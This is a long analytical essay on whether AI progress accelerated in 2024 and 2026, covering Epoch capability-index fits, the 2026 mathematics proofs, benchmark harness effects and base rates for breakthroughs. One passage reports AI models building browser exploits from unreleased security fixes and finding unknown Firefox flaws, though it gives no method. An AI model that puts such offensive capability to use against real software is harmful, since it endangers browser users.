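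The estimated date of the break doesn't fit easily with the most popular explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released the first of these models on 12 September 2024, after the entire 90% range for the break. The mismatch may be a side effect of the method, which fits two lines that must meet at a corner and so can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting line would have to start climbing months earlier to reach the higher scores.

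Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, allowed for a jump. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark with unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
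|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of speed, or both |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | At most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
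| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | Speed grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error of its predictions over the next six months, and repeated this, adding one observation each time. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, one of which kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

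The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any one of these measures, however, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test gave strong evidence against a constant rate of improvement but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

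A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which was too little data to rule out a break.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the other, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. On this reading, 2024 brought both a jump in the level of capabilities and a faster rate of improvement.

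The figure of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a much faster one. The best score among non-reasoning models barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points over the next twelve months, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were therefore also improving faster in 2024, and this began before anyone outside the laboratories could use a reasoning model. The comparison between the two kinds of model also covers mostly different periods, because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Nobody can say how fast non-reasoning models would have improved in 2025 and 2026.

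The disagreement matters less for forecasting the coming year than for explaining 2024. The broken line and the reasoning line imply nearly the same current rate, 14 to 15 points a year, so a forecaster who accepts either would expect about the same ordinary gain.

### The size of 2022 on the index

The standard ECI starts in 2023. For its analysis of the break, Epoch AI relaxed its requirements to include earlier models with fewer test results, which puts 2022 on the same scale as later years. The best score rose from 109.0 (Google's GLaM) at the start of 2022 to 118.6 (GPT-3.5) at the end.

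| Year | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain | Smallest and largest gain the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109.0 (GLaM) | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 9.6 | 0 to 33 |
| 2023 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 7.2 | 0 to 28 |
| 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 142.3 (o1) | 16.5 | 7 to 29 |
| 2025 | 142.3 (o1) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 11.7 | 8 to 19 |

The last column is calculated from opposite ends of the two models' uncertainty intervals. The 2022 intervals overlap, at 89 to 116 for GLaM and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. The extremes are unlikely because both scores would have to be far off in opposite directions, but the true gain could easily have been half or double the central figure. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

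By the central estimates, 2022 was an unremarkable year. The best score rose slightly faster than the average for the period before the break and much more slowly than in 2024. All of the gain came from GPT-3.5, which Epoch dates to 15 March 2022. PaLM, which led many forecasters in April to expect AGI sooner, scored 114.6 and did not set a record. ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, did not raise the best score either.

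The result depends on dating models by release. If GPT-4 were dated by the end of its training instead, the gain for 2022 would rise to 16.8 points, about the same as in 2024. A fair comparison, though, would date every model that way.

These figures make it hard to define a breakthrough as a year like 2022. If the standard is a gain of 9.6 points, ordinary progress since 2024 exceeds it, and forecasting another such year is close to forecasting that the current pace will continue. A standard relative to the earlier trend avoids this problem, but nobody can show that 2022 would meet it. Epoch found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it began its series in December 2021 and has no earlier pace to compare with 2022. The case that 2022 was exceptional has to rest on particular benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, on new methods, and on public use.

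### How soon a speed-up would show

Epoch identified the 2024 break using more than a year of later data. A forecaster would want to detect a break much sooner, so Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how long detection would take. They generated benchmark scores with random noise, assuming that the capability of new models rises along a straight line until a chosen date and then rises faster, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Using only these scores, their program estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a broken line to the leading models, estimated the date of the break, and flagged an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

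With moderate noise and every new model on the faster path, the program detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. It did not detect fourfold or eightfold speed-ups much sooner. Noise had a far larger effect than the size of the speed-up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

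The program also raised many false alarms. In simulated worlds with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that progress doubles in speed during a year, and the program never misses a real doubling. If the average false-alarm rate applies, the probability of a doubling after an alarm is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%, so no acceleration is still much more likely. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

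Real data would probably be harder to interpret. The simulated models differ along one scale of capability, while real ones have different strengths, and laboratories release them at irregular intervals. The tests also covered only lasting changes of speed, although one-off jumps could set off the same alarm. When the team ran the program on the actual record up to late 2025, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. This was the clearest acceleration on record, but it was below the threshold of two, so the program would not have raised an alarm.

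In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) reports lower false-alarm rates, of 5% to 15%, for a program designed to detect a different pattern, in which the acceleration itself keeps increasing. Orban also tested it only on simulated data, because he lacked a suitable real series. With 17 record-setting models in four years, it is hard to establish that the speed changed, and harder to establish that the acceleration is increasing.

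### How real the 2024 break is

Critics of these indices object that capability has no natural unit. The scores show fairly well which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which can make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's horizon has a natural unit, the minute, but analysts still have to choose a scale. Counted in minutes, the gain from Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes, August 2025) to Opus 4.5 (289 minutes, November 2025) was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Few people would accept that conclusion, so analysts use the logarithm of the horizon, on which the same step is about one and a third doublings.

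Epoch AI acknowledges that absolute ECI values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to them, but maintains that a change in the slope still shows faster or slower progress. This holds only if the intervals on the scale are roughly right. A gradual distortion of the scale would turn a straight line into a gentle curve rather than a sharp corner, but 17 points are too few to tell the two apart with confidence. The jump is more certain because it depends only on the ranking of models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2, and stretching the scale cannot reverse their order. The size of the speed-up, whether 1.85 times or more than double, depends much more on the choice of scale.

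Another complaint is that people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out on or after 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch's best estimate for the break. Many of them test programming, mathematics or multi-step work, which reasoning models do best. If the meaning of "general capability" shifted towards these skills just as laboratories began training for them, part of the acceleration would come from the choice of tests. METR's similar result would then be weaker support than it seems, because METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the move between the two sets could bend its trend in the same way.

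The formula gives some protection, because it estimates a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark, and many older models also took the newer tests. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, so developers can't simply report their best scores. Neither precaution helps if the selection of subjects has changed. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that show an acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. WeirdML, the only measure built from a single benchmark, showed no acceleration, as the critics would expect, though its short record could also explain that. A better test would compare old and new models on a fixed set of tasks chosen without reasoning models in mind, but few benchmarks can distinguish among the weak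 models of 2022 and also among the strong ones of 2026.

Even a real acceleration may be temporary. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which at first used very little compute compared with pretraining. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a laboratory can multiply it by ten and raise total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Laboratories seem to have moved quickly through the stage when such increases added little to the total. In its notes on METR's data, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining compute for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A slide at the July launch of xAI's Grok 4 implied 100%, though Epoch thought the true share was lower. On this account, the rapid progress that began in 2024 has to slow down when training becomes too expensive.

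So far the index doesn't show such a slowdown. The top reasoning models gained a steady 14 points or so a year through June 2026, almost a year after Grok 4 launched. That counts against the idea that gains would end as soon as reinforcement learning became expensive, but laboratories have also been increasing their total spending, which would delay a slowdown. The speed-up among non-reasoning models in 2024 is also hard to explain by the training of reasoning models alone. Epoch notes that several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning, more compute used on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. We can't tell from the release dates how much each change contributed.

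## Whether 2026 contained a breakthrough of this size

During 2026 the best AI systems went from failing most of an extremely hard mathematics test to solving nearly all of it, and OpenAI claimed to have solved a problem that had been open for about ninety years. Over the same months the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose only somewhat faster than in the two years before. Steady improvement can produce sudden jumps in a test score, so the two records conflict less than they seem to.

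### The mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdocs wrote its original 50 problems as short research projects, and Epoch AI thought some of them might remain unsolved by AI for decades, according to a description quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the leading models find it too easy for their scores to distinguish them.

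OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which may have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides some evidence against this. GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model in the autumn of 2025, solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch withholds. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* also reports a score of 88% for a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

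On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. This is harder than solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers. The problem is whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity (a point where the solution stops being smooth) in finite time. The Week's *Proof* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, say the proof took from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

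The model behind the proof was new. OpenAI began training it on 28 August, according to its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and three weeks later credited it with solving more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group settled one problem and failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, the model succeeded about once in eleven tries and used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro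 per success. That is very cheap for research mathematics, and it makes the October release stronger evidence of a general ability than the Navier–Stokes proof, on which OpenAI spent millions of dollars.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This check establishes whether a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one announced, and OpenAI's two best-known results both had problems at this stage. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

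The other case is Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Its Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined, or "exists", and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence on 26 October and gave the material to five physicists. Their fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but found that it did not properly credit earlier work.

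Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result falls short of solving even half the prize problem. The official problem statement excludes "weak existence", a proof that some limit exists without establishing its properties, and he says this is what OpenAI proved. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that statement with Edward Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the proof. Nobody claims to have proved the other half of the problem, the mass gap. Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that existence was a very important milestone and that he guessed the mass gap was still far off.

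| Claim | Announced | State of verification by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes solutions can break down | 8 September | Lean code passes, but follows a different argument from the paper; no award of the prize |
| 372 groups of results on open problems | 6 October | Formal proofs for about a third at release |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms | 26 October | OpenAI released the output for experts to examine |
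| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Lean code passes and the committee accepts it; Woit denies that it meets the prize conditions |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | A Lean proof, reported second-hand |

The result in the last row would be the most important if it holds, but the evidence for it is a single weekly newsletter, which is weak support for such a large claim. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* on 26 November that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and that Anthropic had since cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

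A less famous but better-supported result came in early September, when Anthropic's agents translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Outside experts concluded that the translation worked, whereas in May experts had found a similar effort by Meta, covering 26 textbooks, full of errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November, Anthropic said the Fermat job took 30 hours. Even without the disputed discoveries, these results show that AI's ability to write long, checkable proofs changed greatly between spring and autumn.

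### Unfamiliar games and computer security

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by an AI system was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's posts *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results are the best evidence that the year's sudden gains went beyond mathematics, because laboratories cannot easily prepare a model for games it has never seen, although they can train it on similar ones.

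The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found AI gains in computer security above its own earlier trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI later gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch couldn't repeat this with Chrome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

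In early December three American agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, treated it as a big deal but was still waiting for the details, so it can't count for much yet. These abilities also hadn't visibly changed the number of attacks by October. That month Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited Epoch data in which the number of cyber incidents stayed flat after Claude Fable 5 came out in June.

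### The broad indices

For most of 2026 the ECI gave no sign of anything unusual. Then it rose quickly.

| Period | Best ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 15 |
| 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 27 |

Epoch AI had estimated growth of 14 points a year, which would have raised the December record to 168 by 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher, a level the trend would have reached roughly five months later. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but stress that it is a single data point. OpenAI added a second within ten days by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

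There are still good reasons not to announce a new trend. Splitting the year in June exaggerates the contrast, because the slow stretch happened to end then and the fastest five months of any series will look impressive. Epoch also changed how it calculates scores between the two results, though it says this moved the stronger models by only about one point on average. And a higher score did not always mean a better product. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less useful in many ways and mostly kept using an older Claude model.

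People who bet on the index had expected about this much. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave these odds:

| Highest ECI score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | 10% |
| 165–170 | 18% |
| 170–175 | 28% |
| 175–180 | 26% |
| 180–185 | 11% |
| 185 or more | 8% |

The median of that distribution is about 174, which is where the index stood in November.

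Another index shows a similar pattern up to September. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra only four points above OpenAI's previous model, although Astra was saturating FrontierMath Tier 4 at the time. The index's top score then rose from 53 in early September to 65 in mid-November. But Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests in early September because they had become too easy for the models, and it planned further changes, so scores months apart may not be comparable.

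No model in 2026 stood out as GPT-4 had. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The steps between successive leaders have also been smaller. A dozen small steps can add up to as much progress as one big step, but they are less likely to seem like a breakthrough.

Businesses changed even more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Individuals changed faster. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled. Adoption usually trails capability by years, so the figure for firms is good evidence that the models had not yet transformed ordinary business, but weak evidence about what they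 could do.

### How steady progress produces sudden scores

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a modest rise in the ECI can turn a score of 5% into 97.6%. The ECI assumes a logistic curve, on which the log-odds of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), rise linearly with capability. The log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above.

From 5% to 97.6%, the log-odds rose from −2.94 to 3.71, an increase of 6.65 units. The highest ECI score was 147.5 when Tier 4 launched, and Epoch at first gave Astra 167, which is 19.5 points higher. The slope is therefore 0.34 log-odds units per ECI point, or 0.31 with Astra's current score of 169.

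Whether steady progress explains the rise depends on whether the benchmark's curve is really that steep. *a benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that fits a simplified curve to each of Epoch's benchmarks, matches a score of 50% on Tier 4 with an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95% with an ECI of 176. That implies a slope of ln(19)/14.4, or about 0.20. The essay warns readers to take its curves with a lot of salt, but they are good enough to show where the surprise lies:

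| Model | ECI | Score on the fitted curve | Actual score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | 147.5 | 5% | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 9% | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 21% | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 35% | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 54% | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 82% | 97.6% | Corrected |

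The scores stay fairly close to the curve up to GPT-5.2 Pro, whose score comes from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). They depart from it at GPT-5.5, where the problems also changed. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so no model could have scored close to 100% on a set with many such errors. On the corrected problems alone, log-odds rose by 2.6 units from GPT-5.5 to Astra over 10.3 points, a slope of 0.25, which is close to the fitted slope.

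Steady progress explains roughly two-thirds of the 6.65-unit rise, and the corrected problems explain most of the rest. The fitted curve accounts for 4.4 units. GPT-5.5 was 1.7 units above the curve on the corrected problems, which is about how much the change of problems contributed. That is probably an overestimate, since GPT-5.2 Pro was already half a unit above the curve on the old problems. The remaining half a unit or so could come from special training in mathematics, but it is smaller than the effect of a single answer, since one more wrong answer on the 43 problems would have lowered Astra's log-odds by 0.7.

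People didn't see this coming, partly for a technical reason. Until models solve a fair share of a benchmark, their scores all lie on the flat lower part of the curve and give little information about the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues warned in December 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An observer in 2025 who saw a few models score near 5% or 10% had no good way to tell whether models would reach 50% in one year or five.

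### The debate on emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about such jumps before. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper listed dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. These jumps alarmed people concerned with safety, because a laboratory that can't predict an ability from smaller models may not be ready for it.

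Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. On a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

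The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps, and one error anywhere ruins it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The improvement is less than five percentage points when measured on single steps, but when only final answers are marked, the system goes from almost always failing to being dependable.

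The jump often matters, although the word "mirage" suggests otherwise. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and an attack on a browser either works or fails, so all-or-nothing marking measures what people want from these tasks. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it can show improvement before the jump, but this helps only if somebody collects the partial scores in advance.

Some jumps may also occur because a model gains a distinct skill, and not only because of how progress is measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, covers both apparent jumps that depend on the choice of measure and solvable mathematical models in which networks acquire skills in separate units. Both explanations can be right, for different tasks. The FrontierMath figures favour the smooth explanation for Tier 4, where an index built from many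 other tests predicts most of the rise. The ARC-AGI-3 figures fit it less well. Log-odds on that test rose by 5.8 units from Claude Opus 4.6 to Astra, over about 14 ECI points, which is a slope of 0.41 per point. Either the games are all nearly equal in difficulty or the models gained a skill that the index measures poorly.

### One model with two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the higher one with an adapter that had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A long game produces more text than a model can easily keep in its context, so the choice of what to keep matters a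 great deal.

The harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. In log-odds, that is a difference of 6.4 units, nearly as much as FrontierMath Tier 4 scores gained in fourteen months. This comparison overstates the harness's effect, because log-odds grow without limit as a score approaches 100%. Even so, someone who compared March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would have attributed to the model a large gain that came from the harness. OpenAI announced that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation uses 62.7% to compare models.

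Mathematics has similar cases. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* reported a record 48% on the original Tier 4 problems. The system had its own tools and no limit on model calls or generated text. GPT-5 Pro's score rose from 13% to 17% when a problem counted as solved if either of two runs solved it.

A better harness helps its users, and Claude Code's success in 2025 was partly due to its harness. It can even produce a breakthrough in use, as ChatGPT's simple web page did. But the capability criterion requires the same harness from one year to the next. Otherwise the forecast will mix progress in models with progress in the software around them.

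### What the measures miss

An index made of benchmarks, such as the ECI, can miss progress in original mathematics, which is what impressed people most in 2026. A benchmark needs known answers, or at least a quick way to grade them. Proving a new theorem fits neither condition well, and the ECI contains no test of it. If a model became far better at original mathematics and slightly better at everything else, the ECI would rise only slightly.

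The model that produced OpenAI's results had no ECI score when the company announced them, because Epoch can only test models it has access to. OpenAI started training it in late August, so it may have been well ahead of every model in the index. If so, the November scores would reflect part of the same advance, after a delay. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't said how the model relates to its later products.

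AI performance on problems with known answers is a reasonable guide to performance on new ones, but nobody knew beforehand how good a guide it would be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. If the gap is small in other sciences too, benchmarks already capture most of the progress. But mathematics is unusually favourable, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while testing a new drug or material takes months of laboratory work.

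METR's time horizon would be the natural way to settle the dispute because it has no upper limit in principle, but METR has too few long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

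The limit falls in exactly the wrong place. Starting from the 289 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, different speeds of progress would have led to these horizons a year later:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Seven months, the pace before 2024 | 16 hours |
| Four months, the recent pace | 39 hours |
| Two months, twice the recent pace | 308 hours |

METR's tasks can rule out a return to the old pace, because Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 16 hours by the spring, but they can't distinguish the recent pace from one twice as fast, which is the point in dispute. Todd notes that the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is shorter and therefore easier to measure, passed three hours in April. It could still distinguish ordinary from exceptional progress for a while, but eventually METR's tasks will be too short to measure it as well.

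### A verdict under each criterion

By early December 2026, the year had clearly met none of the four criteria, though two of them allow more time for evidence.

| Criterion | Verdict for 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Open, probably no | Four of six laboratories adopting a method first released in 2026 |
| Capability | No | An ECI score of about 184 by 31 December |
| Use or revenue | No for OpenAI, probably yes for Anthropic | Which company counts as the largest developer |
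| Expert forecasts | No verdict | A repeat of a large survey after September |

It is hard to judge whether the method was new because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company trained its mathematical model. Todd credits the progress of the past 18 months to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more compute used for each answer and better software for agents, all of which were in use before 2026. Large teams of agents are the most visible novelty, but most of the October proofs came from one agent working alone. If the model does contain a new method, counting under the rule starts only when OpenAI releases a model that uses it.

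The verdict on capability is firmer. Doubling the earlier pace of 14.5 points a year would have required a rise from 155 to 184. The 19 points gained by November are the most in any year on record, but only 1.3 times the earlier trend. The ratio for 2024 was about 1.7, so on this measure 2026 was a smaller break than 2024, even though 2026 produced far more surprising results. A threshold of 1.5 times the trend, which 2024 would have passed, would have required a rise to about 177.

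The rule leaves unclear which company's revenue must grow fivefold. OpenAI, the largest developer when the year began, went from just over $20 billion of annualised revenue to nearly $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). That is three and a half times as much, so OpenAI falls short. Anthropic was much smaller in January and reached around $65 billion, by Todd's figure, so it passes if it started the year at $13 billion or less. The rule should use whichever company was largest at the start, because otherwise a forecaster could choose the winner afterwards. On that reading, 2026 fails the revenue test. The alternative test, 100 million users for a new product, is still open because a product launched in December has until the following December to reach that number.

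Expert forecasts had barely moved by the summer. In late July, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in October 2032, compared with May 2033 the previous December. That seven-month shift is about 8% of the time that had remained, far less than a third. But the July forecast predates the Navier–Stokes result, and the rule requires surveying the same kind of people again. Mathematicians' reactions suggest that such a survey could show a large shift. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved one of the October results, on the function behind the Riemann hypothesis, would get an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

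2026 would probably meet a criterion for original discovery, based on the results that have survived checking so far. But adding one now, after seeing the results, would be unfair, and 2022 itself would fail it. Such an advance is better considered under the separate question for an expert panel, whether the year matched 2022. A yes vote would mean the panel thought AI had done something new in kind, which could be true even if the ECI gain was well below twice the trend.

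## How often such breakthroughs have occurred

To forecast a single year, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust it for news about that year. The record of AI breakthroughs is short, and different ways of counting them give base rates from about 6% to 31% a year.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*:

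| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers |
| 2017 | The transformer |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Reasoning models |

Alexander was answering people who think AGI needs a new method and conclude that it must be far off. He estimated how long a new method would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The transformer is nine years old, so the wait for another advance of that size has lasted nine years and should last about nine more.

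The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If T years have passed, the next breakthrough comes within t years only if that share is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is:

P(within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The chance reaches 50% when t equals T and 25% when t is a third of T. That is how Alexander gets a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within about five. For a single year the formula becomes 1/(T + 1). Counting to early December 2026, it gives these results:

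| Advance to match | Years since the last one | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 | 6% |
| The transformer | 9 | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 20% |
| The first reasoning model | 2.2 | 31% |

Which row applies depends on the criterion. The year 2024 met the criterion for a new method, so time is now counted from the first reasoning model, and the chance is 31%. It did not meet the criterion for use, so time is still counted from ChatGPT, the last clear success, and the chance is 20%.

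The high figures are suspect because the formula works badly just after an event. One month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the formula would have given a 92% chance of another such advance within a year. It assumes that people ask at a random moment between breakthroughs, but seeing one prompts them to ask about the next, so they tend to ask early in the gap.

### A constant rate

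Lindy's law uses only the date of the last event. A forecaster who trusts the rest of Alexander's list can instead assume that breakthroughs arrive independently, at the same average rate every year. Three came in the 16 years after 2010, a rate of 3/16, or 0.19 a year. (The count leaves out deep learning itself, because the period starts with it.) At a constant rate λ, the chance of a year with no event is e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is:

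1 − e^(−3/16) = 17%

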